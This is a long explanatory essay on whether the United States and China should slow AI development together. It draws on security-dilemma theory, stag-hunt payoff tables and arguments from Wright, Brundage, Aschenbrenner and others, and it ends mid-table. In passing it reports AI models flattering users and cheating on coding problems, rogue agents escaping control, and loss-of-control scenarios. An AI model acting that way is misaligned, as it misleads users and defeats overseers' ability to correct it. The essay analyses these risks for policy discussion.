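# Shared AI risks and the security dilemma: why the United States and China may face pressure to slow down together

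## The security dilemma and the US–China contest in AI

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and each government has reason to worry about what the other will do with it. Some researchers argue that both would be safer if they slowed down together. They say mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and AI agents that escape human control would hurt both countries no matter who built the AI, and fear that one side was about to dominate the other militarily could set off sabotage and retaliation. Other writers want the United States to race and win, or would rely on deterrence, meaning threats severe enough to discourage a bid for dominance. The disagreement centers on the security dilemma, an older idea from international relations that the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, so both may end up less secure.

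### Herz and Jervis

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz described groups that live side by side with no authority above them, as states do. Even if no group wants war, each fears attack and gathers power to protect itself. That power makes its neighbours less secure, so they prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to fear them.

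States mostly don't fight, despite the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, set out to explain why the dilemma has severe effects at some times and almost none at others. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade, whatever the British intended. When a defensive step like this provokes a stronger response, which provokes a still stronger one, the two sides are in a spiral.

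Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. A state that waits may then lose everything, so even a state content with what it has is tempted to strike first. Beliefs about which side has the advantage matter as much as the facts. In 1914 Europe's leaders thought that whoever moved first would win quickly, and they mobilised accordingly, but trenches and machine guns gave defence the advantage. No defence works against nuclear weapons, but an attacker who can expect destruction in return gains nothing by attacking, so Jervis treats secure nuclear forces as the equivalent of a strong defence.

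The other variable is whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Fixed forts, for example, cannot be used to invade a neighbour. States that can protect themselves with forts or similar defences become safer without threatening others, and a state that buys heavy mobile guns instead gives its rivals early warning of a possible attack.

The security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Jervis calls this combination "doubly dangerous" and thinks Europe before the First World War came closest to it. If defence has the advantage, peaceable states can usually live with the ambiguity, as they have through most of history. If the preparations can be told apart but attack has the advantage, aggression remains possible, though it comes with some warning. States can all be safe only when defence has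 the advantage and is recognisable as defence.

### Where AI falls

AI rates poorly on the second variable because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, as the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Software that optimises a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of attack drones, and the same models and data centres serve both purposes. To tell which use a government intended, an inspector would need to see its algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which few governments would show a rival. Nuclear inspections exposed less, because a visit to a power plant revealed little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and suggest that the leading states and companies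 instead agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both may enter a crisis expecting to win it.

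Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept most of this for AI in general but make an exception for a project aimed at AI far beyond human ability. Outsiders could identify such a project because it would need the largest data centres and no part of the economy would yet depend on its product. They concede that the exception weakens if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power. The exception is also weakened because the companies closest to the goal train their biggest models to sell them, so a superintelligence project is hard to distinguish from an ordinary product launch.

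Experts still dispute the first variable, whether AI favors attack or defense. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI might help an attacker invent new biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile missiles on which a rival's nuclear deterrent rests. They also report the doubts of the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat even very advanced AI. A pessimist can place AI in the doubly dangerous category only by assuming that it favors attack.

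### Two games

Game theory reduces the choice to a small table. Suppose each government either restrains its AI development or races. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, and higher is better. In a prisoner's dilemma the numbers might run like this:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

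If China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and so does China, so both race and get 1 when both could have had 10 by holding back.

The trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, looks almost the same. These payoffs are the ones Katzke and Futerman use, with the American number put first:

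| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two tables differ only in the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, which drops from 12 to 2. As a result, each government prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race. The stag hunt gets its name from Rousseau's story, which Jervis retells, of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing.

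Reassurance can lead to restraint in the trust dilemma but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Washington becomes convinced that Beijing will hold back, its gain from racing rises from 1 to 2. In the trust dilemma, the same belief makes restraint the better choice. With the payoffs above, the United States does better by restraint as soon as it puts the chance of Chinese restraint above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be above one in two. So the worse both sides think a race would be compared with joint restraint, the less trust they need, and inspections that supply a little trust can be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone achieve nothing; somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties. Jervis adds that cooperation can also survive in a prisoner's dilemma if the players expect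 to meet again indefinitely. That offers little hope in a race that one side might win permanently.

A trust dilemma can still go wrong. A hunter may fear that another hunter has misunderstood the situation or will be tempted away by a rabbit, and voicing that fear makes the others nervous too. Governments also cannot bind their successors. Sometimes officials don't see the good outcome at all. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covers what would follow if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, but omits the possibility that neither would.

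Which game describes the AI contest depends on how much a country would gain by racing while the other held back. Katzke and Futerman think the gain would be small, because racing would risk war and the winner might lose control of what it had built. Formal models of the AI race give more mixed answers.

### The contest in late 2026

The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while China's strength is spread more widely. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are among the best known. The United States also has far more private investment in AI, at $285.9 billion according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026).

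The size of the American lead is uncertain. On an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Those figures seem to run only to about the end of 2025. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

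China compares better with the United States on test scores. The Stanford index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the figure at around 3% by October, again a record low, though China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the story. The Stanford figure, published in April, is the smallest of these, so they cannot form a single trend.

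A 3% gap in score is also consistent with a gap of several months, because a few points can represent a lot of work when the leading models bunch together near the top of a test. The estimates in months depend on the method used, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so an analyst must either compare a Chinese model with the American one just above or just below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results. Each choice gives a different lag. A fair estimate is four to nine months, excluding any models that laboratories in either country have not released.

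Both governments see military power in AI because it is general-purpose, which also makes it hard to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe expect general-purpose AI to help with defence planning, weapon design and battlefield decisions, so a country that leads in civilian AI also gets much of the military technology. American officials say openly that they mean to lead. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026, quoted in Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), refers to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". In 2024 a congressional commission on China had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work. China's aims are less clear. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to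 superintelligence. If they are right, the United States may be racing harder than China, and American talk of dominance could push China to race harder too.

### Superintelligence and decisive advantage

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, and there is no agreed test for one. (Since September 2026, US officials have used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Superintelligence matters to the security dilemma because it might give one state a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to disarm or dominate its rivals.

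Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for an AI lead to let one country dominate the other. First, military capability would have to jump suddenly. If it grew gradually, rivals would have time to build their own systems and keep rough parity, or to interfere before the lead became unbeatable. Second, the new capability would have to undo nuclear deterrence, since a country cannot safely dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities. Both conditions are demanding. A lead of four to nine months could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself so fast that it made what used to be decades of progress in half a year, but it would matter little if AI spread through armies and economies as electricity did.

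Jervis's account explains why even the possibility of a decisive advantage is dangerous. The fear of being exploited, of holding back while the other side does not, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States can usually live with some of that fear because they are large, difficult to destroy and have time to respond. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought it had no margin, and that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". A government that believes a rival's lead could be decisive also believes it would have no margin, so it will think it too dangerous to wait and see.

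It can have this effect even if it isn't real. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that no AI could make a disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power reliable, partly because nobody could test the plan beforehand and partly because the defender could use cheap countermeasures such as decoys. The strategist Karl Mueller replies in the same volume, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe.

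### What slowing down can mean

A mutual slowdown is any arrangement in which both states deliberately limit the pace of developing frontier AI, the most capable systems. Proposals vary enormously in how much they would require.

Longer testing before release is at the mild end of the options. The United States has a weak, unilateral version. Ferguson recounts that an order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 asks some AI companies to submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before public release, but compliance is voluntary. Staged deployment goes a little further. A developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access as evidence comes in. Neither measure stops a company from training its next model in the meantime, so on their own they slow the spread of AI more than its development.

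A cap on computing power would restrict AI development directly. Governments would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a single model, or how many advanced chips it may gather in one place. Chips and data centres are physical things, so outsiders can hope to find and count them. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a fixed cap restricts development less over time unless governments keep lowering it.

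Other proposals call for outright stops. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 set no end date, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This is a moratorium, the strictest form of slowdown, but it would apply only to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman likewise want a treaty that covers only superintelligence projects. A few writers would go further and replace the national projects with a single international one.

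Whether a proposal binds one country or both matters at least as much as how strict it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a complaint from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That may be true, but a mutual moratorium faces a different objection, that the other side might cheat.

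## The case for slowing down together

The writers who want the United States and China to slow down together make little appeal to altruism. They think a government that cared only about its own country should want the same thing. At its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI could do some kinds of harm to both countries, whichever of them built it.
2. Racing makes those harms more likely.
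3. When one state seems close to a decisive advantage, its rival has reason to do something dangerous to stop it.
4. A joint slowdown would reduce these dangers, and would cost each state less than the dangers themselves.
5. So each government, looking only to its own interests, should prefer a joint slowdown to a race.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The list contains two arguments. Premises 1 and 2 concern harms that both countries would suffer, and premise 3 concerns what a frightened rival might do. Either argument is enough to reach the conclusion if the losses from slowing down are small compared with the danger (premise 4).

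Someone who doubts the shared harms can therefore make the case without them. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this. It supposes that American superintelligence would be certain to stay "contained and docile and in the right hands", and asks American readers to imagine China in the lead instead. It concludes that pushing to win would still bring catastrophe on the American people.

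The United States and China might have reason to cooperate even if neither feared that AI would give the other a decisive advantage. James Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive even very advanced AI, suggests in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that both countries might want to keep AI-enabled weapons away from terrorists, though the many good uses of the same AI would make this extremely hard.

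The choice of argument affects what governments would have to slow down. Fear of dominance is a reason to stop a rush to build superintelligence, but it has little to do with chatbots or medical software. Unemployment and AI-assisted hacking are reasons to slow down products that companies already sell.

The case for slowing down together is hard to make without two premises. The first is that racing makes the shared harms more likely, since otherwise slowing down would only delay them. The second, which every version needs and which has the least argument behind it, is that the benefits of a slowdown outweigh its drawbacks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher with an essay in the same volume, says effective governance would cost a trivial amount compared with what companies are spending on AI. That may be true of inspectors and safety standards, but a slowdown would also delay new medicines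 and economic growth, and none of the writers discussed here estimates the size of that loss.

### Harms that reach both countries

The journalist Robert Wright has argued since 2023 that AI gives the two countries a common interest, most fully in his June 2026 book, *The God Test*. He has written for decades about non-zero-sum games, in which both sides can win or both can lose. This version of the argument doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence. In *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI*, Wright (2023) set aside scenarios in which AI takes over and listed nearer-term problems, including waves of unemployment and better tools for malicious hackers.

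In April 2026 Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, said that hacking between states was not like a pandemic, which threatens everyone. Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, replied that it was very much like one. A terrorist group might obtain AI hackers that copy themselves, and their attacks could spread across borders and wreck energy, communications and financial systems. Or one superpower might mistake a computer failure for the start of a cyberattack and retaliate, setting off a conflict catastrophic for both.

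The runaway hackers are an example of cross-border harm, in which AI built in one country hurts people in another. A rogue AI agent, which acts in ways its makers and users did not intend and cannot readily stop, is another example. Cross-border harm is the best reason to slow down jointly, because no country can prevent it with its own laws. In a *Scaling Laws* discussion of the book, Wright said that a nation could feel secure only if it knew that others were not developing certain kinds of AI (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026).

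Unemployment, by contrast, is a domestic harm that a country suffers mainly from the AI it uses itself. *Fear not the Chinese bots*, an early essay in Wright's newsletter NonZero, uses job losses to answer an argument Americans often make, that they can't slow down because of China. It argues that "if America plunges into chaos, and China doesn't, America will have lost", and that breakneck progress could cause this by bringing mass unemployment and armies of partisan bots to an already polarised country, while China is protected by its stricter rules.

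That reply supports slowing down alone. If job losses fall on whichever country goes fastest, the United States should slow down whatever China does, and a hostile Chinese government should be happy to let it keep racing. Job losses support a joint slowdown only if competition stops each country from protecting its own workers.

### How racing makes the harms likelier

Wright thinks speed matters mostly because adjustment takes time, even though societies do adapt to new technology and people who lose one job may find another. Brundage argues that it matters because companies and countries that compete fiercely will skimp on safety and security, with consequences that get worse as AI becomes more capable.

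Brundage's evidence comes from the leading American laboratories in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a published policy under which it might relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage argues that better testing doesn't explain the change, because the companies would then have fixed more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and widely available coding systems were cheating on programming problems. Experts at RAND, an American research institute, also judged that the companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers.

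This is good evidence that competition shortens testing, but all of it concerns rival companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers after the United States and China signed a treaty. A joint slowdown would keep companies from shortening their tests only if it bound them too, for example through a minimum testing period that applied to all of them.

Brundage thinks that unchecked competition is likely to end in a crisis, and describes four kinds. The first is a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated military systems react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before anyone understands what is happening. The second is a pre-emptive war to stop a rival's AI programme. The third is a biological attack or crippling cyberattack by terrorists using AI. The fourth is a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct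 or stop powerful AI systems. Brundage expects little time to prepare, forecasting that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

Rendall and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states. A race would leave less time for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and would draw money and researchers away from it. It would also hinder cooperation between the two countries on safety research and encourage secrecy, which would hamper public debate about the risks. Developers will also disagree about what is safe, and if each decides for itself, the least cautious one decides for everybody, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. Governments might accept the risk knowingly. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors,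 who fear that officials could tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind.

The unilateralist's curse is also a problem for a pact between two countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states could build the first superintelligence, which would make a two-country agreement worth having for a while. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this advantage would last, because better algorithms will eventually let developers build it with widely available hardware.

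### What a frightened rival might do

Wright pays as much attention to how each country sees the other as to AI itself. In *The God We Deserve*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he gives the example of American export controls on advanced chips. Washington says the controls protect against what China might do with the AI, but he says many people in China think America simply wants to keep a rising power down. Wright asks Americans to consider this view when they predict what Beijing will do next, whether or not they agree with it. Misreadings like this worsen the spiral that Jervis described.

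Wright thinks the AI rivalry could turn violent over Taiwan, whose factories make the most advanced AI chips. As long as China could buy those chips, an invasion that ruined the factories would have hurt China too. In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, Wright argues that US export controls have removed much of that reason for restraint. If the United States drew clearly ahead on the way to superintelligence, China might even want to ruin the factories. The argument is coherent, but Wright offers no evidence that Chinese leaders reason this way. Rendall and colleagues also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

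In *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Wright calls the belief in an existential race with China a "suicidal ideology". Rendall and colleagues want much the same policy but are less sure about the danger of attack. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, unless the rival's AI was clearly improving explosively.

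Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Brundage, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. Kreps argues that the dangerous period is before human-level AI arrives, when each government is guessing what the other has, and that a fast and fairly open race might get both countries through it sooner. Whether or not Kreps is right about racing, a slowdown that did nothing about secrecy could prolong the guessing, so the two governments would have to share information as well as slow down.

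### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing using its advocates' own assumptions. They grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They then argue that a country racing on those assumptions would have to get past three dangers in turn, and that the assumptions make each danger worse.

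The first risk is war. A rival that expects to end up at America's mercy has reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project is complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike that it hopes will not start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack, and reject them all. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might hide the project, but it would have to conceal vast facilities and their electricity use, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

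Their answer about the unaware rival overlooks that a government could race because it expects its rival to become aware in a few years and wants to finish before then. The argument about secrecy is stronger, and it raises a dilemma. The government loses its lead if foreign spies can steal the research, but if they can't, force is the rival's only remaining option.

Even if the United States avoids war, it might still lose control of the AI it has built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that anyone who believes AI could provide a decisive advantage should worry more about losing control than other people do. A system able to overwhelm China's armed forces could overwhelm America's too. And the sudden jump in capability that a decisive lead requires would leave engineers very little time to test whether control methods that worked on weaker systems still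 work.

The last danger is that whoever directed a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup far easier. Human soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would similarly need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. They doubt that anyone could settle those principles properly in a fast, secret project without public input. A race to beat China could therefore endanger the liberal democracy it is usually meant to protect. Wright similarly worries that headlong change will cause disorder, during which an authoritarian takeover from within is most plausible.

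The danger at home probably worries China's leaders less, because they have no liberal democracy to lose. They might still fear a company or faction that controlled such an AI system, but that fear is about who controls it, so they could try to address it by tightening their own control.

*The Manhattan Trap* is an internal critique, so it works only against people who hold both of the racers' assumptions. Someone who expects AI to bring a large lead but not a decisive one can race for that lead with much less to fear on each count. Rendall and colleagues, who don't rely on those assumptions, name three risks of an AI race: a rival could overtake you, the race could start a war, and humanity could lose control of AI. The first is the simplest, since at most one country can win and it might not be the United States. It also supports restraint the least, because a government afraid of losing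 may race faster.

Rendall and colleagues put most weight on loss of control. They argue that because the possible outcome is human extinction, it would be foolish to ignore the risk even if one thinks it unfounded, though they don't claim that losing control is probable. Their argument is reasonable, but advocates of racing can make a similar one about permanent totalitarian rule by whoever gets superintelligence first, a fear that Rendall and colleagues also call reasonable. The size of the stakes therefore can't settle by itself which risk to take.

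Katzke and Futerman ask how two rational racers could stop, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They therefore see the urgent task as keeping Washington from provoking a race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story that China is racing comes almost entirely from Americans and their associates.

### From shared harm to restraint

The case for slowing down together does not show that the two governments will do so. It compares the outcome if both slow down with the outcome if both race, but neither government can choose between those outcomes alone. Each sets only its own policy and has to guess the other's, so it could race even if it agrees that a race is terrible for everyone.

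Katzke and Futerman give the example of American officials who are about to build a superintelligence and think there is a 10% chance that they will lose control of it, with human survival at stake. The officials also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which they regard as just as bad as losing control. They will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. They would hold back if their estimate for China fell below 10%, or if their estimate of losing control rose above 20%.

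Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Wright for *Scaling Laws*, also asked whether any institutions could make cooperation possible. Even the most extreme China hawks, he said, would be glad to cooperate if they could, just as early Cold War strategists would have been glad to see both sides give up their nuclear weapons.

Wright wants more international governance, as decentralised as possible, and in some areas just between the United States and China. But he doubts that a few separate agreements will be enough, because AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. So he also wants "organic transparency", the knowledge that countries pick up about each other through trade, science and travel. Both rest on "cognitive empathy", which means understanding how a rival sees things without necessarily sympathising. These would probably make each government's guesses about the other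 more accurate. But they would take years, and informal contact between American and Chinese business people is unlikely to reveal a classified training run.

A better example from Wright is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Richard Nixon agreed to leave American missiles vulnerable, provided the Soviet Union verifiably did the same. He did so because large missile defences might have undermined deterrence and made nuclear war more likely. Nixon was not a pacifist, and the treaty served American interests. It shows that a self-interested government can accept restraint on a powerful technology if it can check that the other side is doing the same.

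Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race turn the contest into a trust dilemma, so imperfect inspections and satellite images would be enough. They even suggest that if the two governments recognised each other as rational, they would need little inspection, because each would know the other had no reason to cheat. This argument depends heavily on both governments sharing Katzke and Futerman's view of the dangers. Katzke and Futerman admit that political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

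Brundage says that each company and country has an incentive to cut corners, and that they poorly perceive their "higher-level incentive" to escape the situation. He would therefore change the incentives. The United States and China would agree on basic standards, such as keeping humans in charge of AI, protecting the most capable models from theft and preventing AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Outside auditors would check compliance, partly by tracking advanced chips. A country that broke the rules could lose access to new chips, have its existing ones switched off remotely or face tariffs, and in extreme cases a coalition could threaten force. Countries that complied might get early access to the commercial benefits of AI.

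Penalties make sense if each country would otherwise gain by cheating. But American companies and their partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands produce most of the world's advanced chips, so threatening to cut off supplies would work much better against China than against the United States. Beijing might well see such a regime as the export controls under another name. Brundage distinguishes a threat to enforce agreed standards from a pre-emptive attack, but that distinction helps only if China has agreed to the standards.

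Rendall and colleagues look for steps that one country can take without waiting for the other. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that finds a way to align AI has reason to share that method. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also propose bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. Such sharing requires very little trust, and they think it might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI development fail.

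But it would make a race safer without necessarily slowing it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, officials who cut their own chance of losing control from 10% to 2% would have even less reason to hold back if they still feared Chinese dominance as much as before.

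## The case for racing to win

People who want the United States to race usually accept that advanced AI is dangerous. They think it will be less dangerous if America develops it first, or that going slowly has dangers and drawbacks of its own. Some want to race so that the United States can stop at the critical moment, while others see no reason to stop.

### The American government's position

The Trump administration has made winning the AI race its official policy. In July 2025 it published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In a passage that the Washington think tank CNAS reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), the plan argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". In a foreword quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called "unquestioned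 and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan would pursue this by cutting regulation, building data centres and power supplies, and getting allies to build on American technology. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the CNAS commentators, pointed out that talk of dominance is hard to reconcile with recruiting allies, who already worry about depending on American companies.

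The Pentagon went further in January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, describes three memoranda from January 9 and a speech that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave three days later. According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* also quotes him as saying that his department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks".

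Trump has kept to this position despite calls from industry leaders to slow down. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to do so to let safety measures catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. The next day, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would itself help with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he ruled out working with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

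In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would "stifle SI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general. At the same meeting, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

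These statements contain more confidence than argument. For the reasons behind them, one has to look mostly outside the government.

### Lasting military superiority

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the classic statement of the military argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers working nonstop. He argues that they could make a century of military progress in less than ten years, so any country without them would soon be fighting with obsolete weapons.

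Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, as the American-led coalition's technological lead was in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology such as guided weapons and night sights. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. With superintelligence, Aschenbrenner argues, better sensors would find submarines and mobile missiles, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

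Defeat might also be permanent, because a dictator whose soldiers and police were obedient machines would no longer have to fear coups or revolts. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to know what China's leaders would do with such power, but their record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, makes it seem reckless to let them have it.

The comparison with Iraq depends on how fast military technology would improve. If a century of progress took ten years, ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, which matches the technology gap in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would be worth only five years. For six months to be worth 20 years, weapons would have to improve 40 times faster than normal, and factories would have to keep up with the designs. Aschenbrenner suggests that a few months could be decisive if AI improved itself explosively, perhaps through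 hacking that shut down the other side's forces. The Gulf War is not evidence for this much more speculative claim.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any country could get far enough ahead. They describe AI progress in numbered levels. An army with level-30 AI might easily crush one with level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could crush one with level 29. Rivals can also stay close by training their own models on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that most people place AI companies at two or three on a scale of five security levels, where the highest would keep out the best-funded state hackers. Rivals who can't steal the model may turn to sabotage instead.

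An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI, could quickly open a large gap between the two countries. But a country has a decisive advantage only if somebody there still controls the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the faster the explosion, the harder it would be to keep control. Like Rendall and colleagues, they think that if the United States races, it could provoke China to race too.

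They admit that none of this is conclusive. AI might find bugs so well that theft becomes impossible, or algorithms might keep improving without the diminishing returns that have helped followers catch up. The military argument is therefore still a reason to worry about a small chance of a terrible outcome. But the same replies make second place less frightening. If a follower can usually catch up by copying, the United States could catch up that way too, although a secret Chinese state project would probably be harder to copy than an American company.

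### A lead to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner shares the fear of losing control of AI that advocates of a joint slowdown have, but he sees it as a reason to race. He argues that during an intelligence explosion, the United States might need to pause for perhaps six months to make sure it could still control its systems, or to shift much of its computing power from building stronger AI to making it safe. It could do this with a two-year lead over its rival, but would find it too risky with a lead of only two months.

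Aschenbrenner thinks it "fanciful" to expect a treaty to provide that time. Governments that took the dangers seriously would also know that a lead of a few months could decide the outcome, so each would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other to do so. The superpowers could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons and cheating would have gained little, whereas cheating on an AI treaty might bring a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner would therefore offer China a deal only once America was clearly winning. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return America would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits.

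How much safety work a lead pays for depends on what the rival does during the pause. Take an invented example in which the United States is six months ahead, meaning that China would need six months at its present speed to reach the point where America now stands. The United States then stops to work on safety. China may carry on as before, or it may take the pause as a sign that the decisive stage has come and put everything it has into catching up. The time available is:

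months for safety work = (lead − months kept in reserve) ÷ China's new speed as a multiple of its old speed

| China's speed during the pause | Months until China draws level | Months if the US keeps two in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 6 | 4 |
| one and a half times as fast | 4 | 2.7 |
| twice as fast | 3 | 2 |

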